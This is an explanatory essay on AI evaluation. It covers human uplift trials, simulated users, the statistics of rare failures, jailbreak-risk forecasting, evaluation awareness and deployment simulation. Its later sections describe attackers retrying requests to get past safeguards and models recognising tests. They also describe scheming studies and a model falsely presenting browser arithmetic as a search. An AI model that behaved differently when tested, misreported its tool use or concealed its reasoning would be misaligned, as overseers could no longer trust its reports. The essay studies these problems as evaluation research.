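All three models date from 2024. A newer model that asks about symptoms before it answers might do much better, so 34.5 per cent is not a reliable estimate for today's assistants. A higher benchmark score would not show whether it does, though, since the 2024 models already scored almost 95 per cent.

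Even a comparison with doctors can hide the most serious errors. The same paper describes a model that outscored doctors overall but was not significantly better at including "cannot-miss" diagnoses, which are conditions too dangerous to overlook.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

A model may help people less than its test score suggests. That is a concern in medicine, but it would be reassuring where the danger is that a model helps people develop biological weapons. In most earlier public studies of that danger, people planned or looked things up but did not handle cells and liquids.

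In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested novices in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions.

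The participants worked on tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The three central tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that carried a gene for a fluorescent protein. Participants were given goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The models had no safety classifiers. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

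Four of the 77 people with models (5.2 per cent) completed all three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The ratio of these success rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubling it.

The interval is so wide because hardly anyone succeeded. The researchers planned the trial assuming success rates of 18.8 per cent without models and 40.4 per cent with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it cannot show that the models were harmless.

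Other results from the trial suggest that the models helped a little. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance overall but was significant among participants who attended nearly all the sessions. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people with models than without reached the step. After seeing the results, the researchers combined all the tasks in a statistical analysis and estimated the improvement on a typical task at about 1.4 times, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

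Records of the participants' activity help explain why the benefit was so small. The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often supplied wrong sequences and reagents for assembling DNA. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because videos can show how to do the work by hand. Forty per cent of the participants with models never uploaded an image. All participants had four hours of training in using AI, but better training might have helped them get more out of the models.

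Novices gained much more in a study done entirely at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that models raised their accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent on a collection of biology tests. The exception was a long written virology task, on which novices did about equally well with and without models. On many tests, novices with models did as well as the models alone, or better, so a model's own score isn't an upper limit on what people can do with it.

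That study also used models from 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Opus 4, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares earlier uplift studies. Because both studies used models of roughly the same generation, the kind of task probably explains much of the difference. The comparison also lists several older studies that found no significant uplift, but these were small (one laboratory study had eight participants).

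The laboratory trial could also have turned out differently with newer models. A model that gets the DNA sequences right would remove one of the main obstacles, and Hong and colleagues note that some specialised tools already make fewer of these errors. Learning to handle cells from written instructions may remain hard for longer. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case, and it can't show that Anthropic was wrong to treat Opus 5.5 as having crossed its CB-1 threshold for help to people with basic training.

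The trial also left out parts of the real task. Participants did not have to equip a laboratory or obtain the materials, and they did the steps separately rather than as one project. A real attacker would face these obstacles but might have more than eight weeks, so it isn't clear whether the trial made success look easier or harder than it would be.

### Experienced software developers

The 19 per cent slowdown mentioned at the start comes from METR's first trial of experienced programmers. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, asked 16 developers to list 246 real tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers then chose at random, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut the time they needed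 by 24 per cent. Afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20 per cent, although the tasks had taken longer with AI.

Other developers had worked faster with even older tools. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) ran a trial with 96 Google engineers and estimated that AI cut the time for a complex task by about 21 per cent, with a wide margin of error. The two trials are compatible. Becker's developers already knew their projects extremely well, so the AI may have had less to add.

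METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It included ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks.

| Developers | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
| Second trial, ten returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
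| Second trial, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

The second trial doesn't establish a speed-up, since both its intervals include zero. But METR considers the figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the benefit, because the trial missed many of the people and tasks that stood to gain most. Many developers no longer wanted to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of those who did take part told METR they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting jobs that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without.

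METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made it harder to keep people who preferred to work with AI. Some developers ran several AI agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

METR believes developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than they had been a year earlier. The first trial is still good evidence about early-2025 tools and about how badly people can judge their own speed, but it is no longer a good guide to whether AI slows programmers down.

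The size of the current benefit is unknown. In a later survey of workers by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Of all the groups surveyed, METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in the value of their work, possibly because they knew about the gap found earlier between what people believed and what was measured. Epoch AI, a research organisation, used language models to estimate how long engineers would have needed to produce the same code without AI. It found signs of a benefit but describes its figures as an upper bound on the time saved, because people without AI would have built less or built something different.

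### Errors in both directions

In these experiments, people mostly got less help from the models than test scores or their own expectations had suggested. The implications for risk depend on the use. A medical benchmark that overstates a model's help may lead a health service to offer the public a useless tool, while a biology benchmark that overstates help to novices may lead a developer to restrict legitimate research unnecessarily. Lowering all dangerous-capability scores by a standard amount would be unwise, because the laboratory trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect and used models that are now old.

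A test without users can also miss a harm completely, such as doctors no longer checking an AI assistant's notes because the notes are usually right. Developers discover some of these harms only after release, but testing with people can reveal others earlier.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried to combine the two approaches in its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) describes three levels of testing. Model testing uses a fixed set of prompts. In red teaming, testers try to make the application break its rules, and in field testing, people use it as they would in ordinary life.

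*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports on the pilot, in which five organisations submitted seven applications. The applications had to plan meals, plan trips or discuss a television series without giving away the plot. These harmless tasks stood in for more serious ones. An application that reveals the end of a series might also reveal private or dangerous information, and one that ignores a user's allergies might fail to adapt to users in other ways.

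People then labelled the conversations, and the red teamers and field testers filled in questionnaires. NIST (2025) turned the answers into scores from 0 to 10, where a higher score means more risk that the application doesn't do what its users need. It published these examples for three of the applications:

| Level of testing | Trip planner | Television guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
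| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |

NIST warns against comparing the columns, because each is for a different application and task. Within each column, however, the fixed prompts made the trip planner and the television guide look less risky than ordinary use did in field testing, and the meal planner look more risky. The pattern is the same if one counts only the annotators' labels, so the questionnaires do not explain the difference.

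The choice of prompts may explain the difference. The meal planner's fixed test was a sequence of eight requests about food for the Fourth of July, which mentioned the user's nut allergies, a person with coeliac disease and a wish for the food to be as raw as possible. Field testers planned meals around their own diets, and probably asked for fewer difficult combinations of dietary needs. The television guide's fixed test had only three prompts, all about *Friends*, while field testers chose their own series.

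The pilot is useful as a demonstration, but its evidence is weak. It used so few prompts that changing one or two might have changed a score considerably. In 111 of 964 judgements, annotators could not tell whether an application had broken a rule. The pilot also did not test whether the stand-in tasks predict more serious failures. NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* states that ARIA is not meant for oversight or certification, so a developer could not use a good score as official approval.

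According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, about 40 researchers found 139 new ways to break leading AI systems in a two-day exercise under NIST's ARIA programme, but NIST never published the results. NIST does list a planning manual for ARIA-style evaluations, dated September 2026.

### Whether simulated users can replace people

Testing with people is slow and expensive, so many evaluators use a language model to play the user. The simulated user receives a goal, such as returning a pair of shoes, and talks to the AI agent under test until the matter is settled. A computer can run thousands of these conversations overnight.

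Simulated users tend to make the agent's job easier than people do. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 airline and online-shop customer-service tasks from the benchmark τ-bench. They then gave the same tasks to 31 simulated users, who dealt with the same agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6 per cent of the tasks with people and in up to 77.8 per cent with simulated users.

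The simulated customers tended to give their name, email address and order number at once, whereas a real customer might give only a first name and mention a return. Short messages made up 29 per cent of what people wrote but only 1 per cent of what GPT-4o wrote in the same role. People also complained more openly when something went wrong. An agent tested only with simulated customers could therefore score highly but handle vague or angry customers badly once a company had bought it.

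Zhou and colleagues told one model to behave more like a person when it simulated users on 50 tasks. Some of its habits became more human, but its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on their 100-point index. Four models that other researchers had trained to imitate users or people did no better than the best general models. More capable models were not reliably better at simulating users.

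The benchmark's automatic scoring was also a problem, which even perfect simulated users would not have corrected. People judged that 70.6 per cent of the conversations it marked as failures had succeeded, and that a third of those it marked as successes had failed or only partly succeeded.

Simulated users can also make an agent look worse than it is. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on 18 of the shopping tasks. On tasks picked because the agent had failed five times out of five with a simulated user, it succeeded 30.8 per cent of the time with Americans. On tasks where it had succeeded 60 per cent of the time with a simulated user, it succeeded 39 per cent of the time with Americans. Chance may account for part of the first difference, since the agent might have succeeded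 at some of the failed tasks on a sixth attempt, but it is less likely to explain the second.

Results in this study also differed between groups of users. The agent succeeded in 50.6 per cent of tasks with white Americans who spoke standard American English, and in 39.4 per cent with black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1 and 33.4 per cent, although the second figure comes from only 22 people. Differences between the countries were smaller and not statistically significant.

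A company that tested this agent only with a standard simulated user would have measured a single success rate and missed that the agent served some customers much worse than others. It could instruct a simulated user to write in a particular dialect, but it would still need real speakers to judge the imitation.

Both studies asked people to role-play in English, so their results may not apply to a patient with real symptoms or a programmer with a deadline. They do support the approach Zhou and colleagues recommend, which is to compare agents broadly with simulated users, then have people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each area. If the agents rank differently with people, the evaluator should not rely on the simulation for claims about real users.

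### When a human study is worth its cost

A realistic study can take a lot of time. In the laboratory trial, the 153 participants would have spent almost 24,000 hours in the laboratory if they had all attended every session. The trial lasted eight weeks, and its results came out almost six months after it ended. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after first announcing that the model might have reached the Critical level, so a trial of this length could not have informed the release decision unless it had begun much earlier. Two new models also came out during the trial, and the researchers gave participants access to them.

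Spending less can undermine a study, as METR found when it cut the pay of the developers in its study. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that uplift studies should give up on statistical power and instead describe in detail what people do. Watching how novices react to their mistakes might suggest new safeguards, such as having the model refuse to explain common laboratory equipment. But an AI developer deciding whether a threshold has been crossed also needs to know how large the effect is, which a few detailed observations can't show. The laboratory trial recorded individual steps as well as final success, so it produced useful evidence even though almost nobody finished.

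The right study design also depends on the decision it will inform. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, notes that people may perform better if they can ask several models to check one another's work. Giving participants several models suits a study of what a determined person could do with all the AI available. It is less suitable for a developer deciding about a single model, because the developer could not tell how much of the help came from that model. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, there are hardly any established rules for such choices.

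In *Why AI evals need to reflect the real world*, Chowdhury and Kumar want companies to test each product's tasks with real users before and after release. Chowdhury has a commercial interest in this recommendation because she founded a company that is building the infrastructure for such evaluations. The experiments still support testing with users when an application's safety depends on what they do. They give less reason to involve people in checking whether a program runs or a dose matches a table.

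Many useful studies take far less time than the laboratory trial. Participants in the shopping study, for example, needed only 35 to 40 minutes for their four tasks. Developers could run the slower studies regularly, without waiting for a particular release, and use the results to judge what benchmark scores mean for people. They would have to repeat the studies as models and users changed. METR's first result, for example, may have become outdated within a year.

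The hospital could run a small study before its note-taking assistant is used on the wards. It might take 200 correct notes about invented patients, so that nobody is at risk, remove a drug allergy from 20 of them, and ask doctors to check all 200 at the pace of a normal shift. In the example at the start, doctors caught nine omissions in ten and missed one about every 200 days. If they caught only 12 of the 20 in the study, the hospital should expect them to miss one about every 50 days. Doctors may also read more carefully than usual when they know they are in a study, so they could miss omissions more often than that in normal work.

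## What a finite set of tests can show about rare failures

Suppose the hospital checks 200 of its assistant's notes and finds no missing drug allergies. An assistant that left an allergy out of one note in 100 would still pass this check about 13 per cent of the time. At 500 notes a day, it would leave an allergy out of about five. So after a clean result, the hospital needs to know how high the failure rate could still be.

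### How high the rate can be after a clean run

If a system fails in a share p of its uses, it passes a single test with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually reject any failure rate that would give a clean run less than a 5 per cent chance. To find the highest rate that remains, they set the probability of a clean run to 0.05 and solve for p:

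(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. This value of p is the 95 per cent upper limit, which for the hospital's 200 notes is 1.5 per cent, or about seven notes a day.

| Tests without a failure | 95% upper limit | Failures a day at that rate, with a million uses a day |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 29,500 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
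| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% (one in ten million) | 0.1 |

The true rate may be far below the limit, or even zero. The probability that it is below the limit also depends on what the hospital had reason to believe before the test, for instance from an earlier version of the assistant, so it is not necessarily 95 per cent.

Whether running 30 million tests is practical depends mostly on how they are graded. Automated tests at one cent each would cost $300,000, which a large developer could pay. If a doctor spent a minute on each note, grading would take 500,000 hours.

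Sheahan and Carroll (2026), researchers at OpenAI, used the same calculation. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, they had models write new replies in about 100,000 public conversations. They note that a failure would need a true rate of roughly 0.003 per cent to have a 95 per cent chance of appearing at least once in a sample that size.

### What aircraft software taught engineers

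Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. The usual target for airliners is no more than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. By the same calculation, supporting that figure would require three billion hours of testing without a failure, which would take about 340,000 years on one computer, or about 34 years on 10,000 computers running at once.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that statistical testing could not establish such low rates. They also considered a popular workaround, in which separate teams write versions of the same program and the versions vote. The calculated failure rate is tiny only if the versions fail independently, and showing that they do would again take an impossible amount of testing.

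The same difficulty arises when a developer relies on several safeguards, because testing each one separately doesn't show how often they fail together. If a model wrongly answers one dangerous request in 1,000, and a classifier misses one dangerous answer in 1,000, the combined failure rate is one in a million only if their failures are independent. A request disguised as fiction might get past both, so the true rate could be anywhere up to one in 1,000, and the developer has to test the two safeguards together to estimate it.

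In the same year, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini showed in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that a program that has run for some period without a failure has only about an even chance of running for the same period again without one, if engineers know nothing else about it. An assistant that got through a trial month without a serious error would therefore have about an even chance of getting through the next month, and a much smaller chance of getting through the next year.

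Littlewood and Strigini asked whether other evidence, such as experience with similar products, a careful development process or mathematical proof, could make up for the limits of testing. They found all of these useful, but not enough to justify a claim that complex software fails only once in a billion hours. Developers of language models have less of this evidence, because nobody wrote the weights line by line or can yet prove what they will do.

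Most applications don't need to be as reliable as an airliner, and a computer can run many chat tests at once. If the worst that can happen is an occasional clumsy sentence, 1,000 tests may be plenty. The results from aviation matter for failures so harmful that even one in ten million would be too many.

### What the limit takes for granted

The 3/n limit holds only if the tests are independent and representative of actual use, the scorer catches every failure, and the system stays the same.

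Tests are often less independent than they look. A software firm testing a medical assistant might write 100 consultations and have a language model reword each one 100 times. If the assistant's mistakes depend on the medical facts and not on the wording, these 10,000 tests provide little more information than 100 independent tests. If there are no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is then close to 3 per cent instead of 0.03 per cent. A common approximation of the equivalent number of independent tests divides the total by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions of each case and ρ measures how closely the results for one case agree, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Even if ρ is only 0.1, the 10,000 tests are equivalent to about 917 independent tests, and the limit is 0.33 per cent. The firm has to estimate ρ from tests in which some cases failed, because without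 failures all the results are the same.

Leaving even a small share of uses out of the tests can have a larger effect. Suppose the 10,000 tests represent 99 per cent of uses perfectly, but the other 1 per cent are in a language nobody tested. The assistant might fail every time in that language, so the limit for all uses is about 1.03 per cent. At a million uses a day, that is 10,300 possible failures instead of 300. A million more tests in the languages already covered would still leave the limit at about 1 per cent, while 300 tests in the missing language, if none failed, would lower it to about 0.04 per cent.

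If the scorer catches only a share s of the failures, the limit becomes 3/(n × s), so a scorer that misses half of them doubles the limit. The firm can estimate s by planting errors in good notes. A scorer can also reject good notes. If it wrongly rejects one in 1,000, it will report about ten failures in 10,000 tests of a perfect assistant, so somebody has to check every reported failure.

The formula also requires the system to stay the same after the test. If the firm finds a failure and corrects it, the clean tests from before the correction were run on a different system. The formula does not show whether those results still count as evidence about the corrected system.

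A rate of misbehaviour measured in one month could be wrong for the next, even if the model keeps the same name. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT conversations across several releases of OpenAI's GPT-5 series. For the median kind, the rate varied more while one model was in use than it changed between that model and the next. The model itself was not necessarily the cause, because OpenAI had updated the models' instructions during these periods and users may also have changed what they asked.

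### Finding a failure and measuring how often it happens

Red teams look for failures where they expect to find them, so their success rate does not show how common those failures are in ordinary use. If a red team gets a harmful answer in 50 of 1,000 attempts, it has proved that the failure is possible. The rate in ordinary use could be one in 20 million if hardly anybody writes such requests, or higher than 5 per cent if the red team missed a common cause.

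OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking includes a set of tests made up of cases that earlier models had handled badly. OpenAI states that the error rates on these tests do not represent average traffic. The scores are still useful for comparing models on difficult cases.

Sometimes a single failure is enough for a decision. Palia and colleagues give the example of a model that provides usable help with building a chemical weapon. One confirmed case may justify restricting the model, and knowing the exact failure rate would add little. The rate matters more when deciding whether a hospital can accept an occasional formatting error.

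The 3/n limit also does not apply to deliberate attacks, because it assumes that uses are drawn at random from the same population as the tests, and attackers choose what to send. Suppose one request in ten million gets past a model's safeguards. Ordinary users will rarely send one by accident, but an attacker who discovers one can send it every day and publish it for others.

Attackers can also retry a failed request. A model's output is usually partly random, so the same request can produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. If a request works 1 per cent of the time, an attacker who sends it 300 times has a 95 per cent chance of at least one success.

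Palia and colleagues treat a red team's result as evidence about the search it carried out, not about everything an attacker could achieve. If experts find nothing in 40 hours, that result cannot support a claim such as "fewer than one attack in 10,000 will succeed".

### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

A test that records only pass or fail discards useful information. A model might refuse two dangerous requests when tested, yet have a one-in-a-billion chance of answering one and a one-in-50 chance of answering the other. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure this chance, which they call the elicitation probability, and use it to predict failures that have not yet appeared.

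Evaluators can measure how often a model answers a request harmfully by sending the same request many times and counting the harmful answers. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so they can also choose one specific harmful answer and calculate the probability that the model would produce it. This second method takes less computation, but it misses harmful answers that are worded differently.

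The forecast depends on how the riskiest request gets worse as the number of requests grows. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one request in n exceeds. In 1,000 requests, the riskiest will typically have a probability near Q(1,000). For large n, Jones and colleagues expect the following relation, which comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample:

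−ln Q(n) = k × n^(−d)

They estimate k and d from the ten riskiest requests in a small test, then calculate Q for a much larger number of requests. In a simplified example with invented figures, suppose a test shows that Q(100) is one in a million and Q(1,000) is one in 10,000. The logarithm has then shrunk by a third while the number of requests has grown tenfold. If it keeps shrinking at this rate, the forecast is as follows:

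| Requests | Chance that the riskiest one gets a harmful answer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 | Forecast |

A developer that sent each of the 1,000 test requests once would probably see no harmful answers. But the worst of 100,000 requests is still forecast to produce a harmful answer about once in 60 attempts, often enough for a persistent attacker to get one.

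Small risks can add up over many requests. If each of 100,000 requests has a one-in-100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63 per cent.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. They had a model generate the requests, then used between 100 and 1,000 of them to predict how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 requests would be. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, and 86 per cent of the time when they used 900 requests to predict the result for 90,000.

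But the average error across all the settings was 1.7 on a logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The method underestimated the danger in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the test requests instead of focusing on the riskiest. Underestimates are worse than overestimates here because they could persuade a developer to release an unsafe model.

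The researchers also forecast whether different system instructions would lead a model to choose misaligned actions in multiple-choice questions, such as resisting being switched off. The forecast probabilities were off by 0.05 on average, but by 0.14 in the cases that matter most, where no instructions in the small test had made the model prefer the misaligned answer.

The method has limits that more computing power would not remove. It relies on only ten requests, so a different small test can give a different forecast. It also assumes that future requests will come from the same population as the test, and Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when users or attackers change their behaviour. Nobody has checked the forecasts at the scale of real deployment, though the curve may continue in the same way that far. The largest forecasts covered up to 500,000 requests, while leading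 models receive billions of messages a day.

Other researchers estimate how often one particular request succeeds. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2025) found that, in small models, searching for inputs that cause a rare output gave better estimates than random sampling. Pernice and Aranguri blended the small model Qwen 3 4B with a version whose refusals had been disabled. They measured how often blends in different proportions complied with a harmful request, then extended the trend to the original model. This identified which requests would ever succeed as well as random sampling did, with up to 30 times fewer attempts. The method needs a less safe version of the model, which developers usually have and outsiders often don't. It also relies on a trend that is only an observed pattern in one small model.

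### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use, can make tests unrepresentative even when the evaluator has chosen the tasks carefully. Suppose a model recognises 95 per cent of its tests and always behaves well in those. If it passes 10,000 tests, only 500 of them show how it behaves with ordinary users, and the upper limit on its failure rate rises from 0.03 to 0.6 per cent. If it recognises every test, the results set no upper limit.

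*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) reports a joint study by Apollo Research and OpenAI of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. A new training method greatly reduced scheming in the tests, but the models had also become better at recognising when they were being tested. This made it harder to tell how much of the improvement would last outside the tests.

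In January 2026, Apollo tested early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to the model's system card, as quoted in a forum post by Ivanov, Apollo found no flagrant misalignment, but the model often mentioned that it was being tested. Ivanov reports that this was one reason Apollo could not properly assess the model's alignment. When a model shows that it knows it is being tested, a clean result is much weaker evidence than one would expect from the number of tests.

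Williams and colleagues compared conventional tests of GPT-5.2 with real ChatGPT conversations. They had a separate copy of the model sort the transcripts and used other automated checks to look for signs of awareness in GPT-5.2's own reasoning.

| What they measured | Conventional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts that the separate copy labelled as tests | 98.9 to 100% | 5.4% |
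| Reasoning about how people supervise or score the model | 0.8 to 76% | 0.12% |
| Explicit reasoning that the situation was an alignment test | 1.2 to 26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |

The near-perfect scores in the top row show only that a model can spot a test when asked to look for one. Models often recognised the tests by their exam-style questions or requests for a file called "solution.py". A model that recognises a standard programming exercise as a test may have no reason to solve it differently. Recognition matters more when a test gives the model a chance to cheat or deceive. GPT-5.2 reasoned about supervision most often in these tests, in 62 to 76 per cent of samples.

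### Tests made from real conversations

Building tests from real conversations makes them harder to recognise. OpenAI's researchers described such tests in December 2025, and Williams and colleagues developed the method further in 2026, calling it "deployment simulation".

The researchers begin with a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, after removing information that could identify the users. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply. An automated audit then searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and a language model grades each reply for the known kinds. If 20 replies in 100,000 contain a certain failure, the researchers forecast the same rate after release. Once the new model is public, they grade its real conversations in the same way and compare the results with the forecast.

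OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For the last release, GPT-5.4, it tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including sexual content that OpenAI prohibits and lying about the use of tools. Its forecasts of how often misbehaviour would occur were off by a median factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7.

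Simulated conversations also largely avoided the problem of models detecting that they are being tested. The separate copy of GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1 per cent of the simulated conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real conversations.

In 12 of the 13 cases where a rate changed by at least half between models, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall. Tests built from deliberately difficult prompts were right in seven of the 13. Those prompts also came from real conversations, but they were worse for forecasting because the researchers had chosen them for causing trouble.

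The simulation did less well against a simple forecast that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the model before it. The simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but no better overall on the measure the researchers had chosen in advance. Among the 11 kinds whose rates changed by at least half, it was more accurate for eight. This is encouraging, since large changes matter most, but a developer cannot know before release which rates will change.

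The timing of the forecasts also weakens the evidence. The researchers registered their predictions for GPT-5.4 before its release, then improved the simulation and registered new ones about six weeks later. They had not yet looked at the results, so they could not have fitted the new predictions to them. But only the revised predictions beat the difficult prompts by a statistically significant margin. The researchers made all their forecasts for the earlier releases in hindsight.

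The largest prediction error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do a sum and falsely presents this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. The researchers traced most of this error to differences between the simulated system and the real one, not to changes in what users asked. If the two systems had matched perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

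Calculator hacking is also the best evidence that the method can discover new problems. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers found afterwards that their audit would have caught it before release. But it was fairly common, so this single success does not show that the audit would catch a rare failure.

### Simulating agents and using public data

An agent is harder to simulate than a chat because it changes things as it works. Letting an unreleased model repeat an employee's task on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model imitate the tools, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's staff. At first, a model that had to tell real sessions from simulated ones mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6 per cent of the time. After the researchers gave the model imitating the tools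 the original session, a copy of the code, past tool results and read-only access to network services, the error rate rose to 49.5 per cent, almost the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

Outside evaluators cannot see users' private conversations with a developer's models, but they may be able to use public ones. Sheahan and Carroll tried this with WildChat, a collection of conversations that users agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. In the tests by Williams and colleagues, forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. An outsider could therefore learn roughly which failures are common and which are rare.

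WildChat was much less useful for failures linked to agents, such as claiming to have finished work the model had not done. Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times larger for these than for other failures. Two-thirds of the conversations they used had no more than two user messages, so the data contained few long tasks in which such failures could occur.

### What old conversations cannot anticipate

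Past conversations contain only what people asked an earlier model to do. If a new model can run a laboratory robot or work alone for a week, those conversations will not include such tasks. People may also trust a more capable model with more important work, or discover new ways to misuse it. Williams and colleagues caution that their results do not show the method would still work after a sudden jump in a model's capabilities.

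Their ChatGPT sample also excluded business accounts, conversations with attached files, and software that calls the models directly, so it did not represent applications like the hospital's assistant. Each simulation produced only one reply. Simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts in early experiments, but a test of this kind could still miss harm that builds up over a long conversation.

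The forecasts also depend on how well the graders detect failures. The same graders score the conversations before and after release, so a forecast can match the later result perfectly even if the graders miss the same failures both times. To detect deception, the graders rely partly on the model's written reasoning, which would stop being useful if future models learned to conceal their intentions there.

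Tests that use real conversations have the same limit as any other finite set of tests. OpenAI says the rarest failure its experiments could measure occurs in about one in 200,000 messages. ChatGPT handles more than 2.5 billion messages a day, so a failure slightly rarer than that could happen about 12,500 times a day without appearing in the forecast. Evaluators could oversample the conversations most likely to go wrong and correct for this in the calculation, but they would first need to know which conversations those are.

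OpenAI therefore continues to use red teaming and targeted tests for rare and severe dangers. It also builds tests from failures it has already seen. For example, after incidents with a model designed for long tasks, it paused internal use of the model and turned the failures into adversarial tests. It reports that improving the model's results on these tests led to safer behaviour in actual use.

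## Evaluation and monitoring after release

When millions of people use a model, failures that its tests missed soon occur. But nobody reads most of the conversations, so the developer still has to find the failures.

### From a signal to a new test

The developer learns from real use by first releasing the model to a small share of users and collecting signals, such as complaints, usage records and reports from outside researchers. If a signal suggests a fault, staff check whether the fault is real and what causes it. They then correct it or withdraw the model, and write a test that would have caught the fault. The next version has to pass this test before release. In the standards that Ziosi and colleagues follow, monitoring accompanies every stage of risk management, so the developer may also respond to a signal by adding a danger to its list or changing a limit it had set.

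A small first release limits the harm from a common fault but is unlikely to reveal a rare one. Suppose an assistant has a million uses a day, and people notice and report one failure in 50. On average, the first reported failure is then the 50th, whether the developer releases the assistant to everyone or only to a few. More failures follow while staff investigate. If d is the share of failures that people report, λ is the number of failures a day, and T is the number of days from the first report to the correction, then:

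expected failures = 1/d + λT

The table uses d = 1/50 and T = 10 days.

| Failure rate | Share of users with access | Failures a day | Average wait for the first report | Failures before the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 5 days | 150 |
| 1 in 1,000 | All | 1,000 | 72 minutes | 10,050 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 0.1 | 500 days | 51 |
| 1 in 100,000 | All | 10 | 5 days | 150 |

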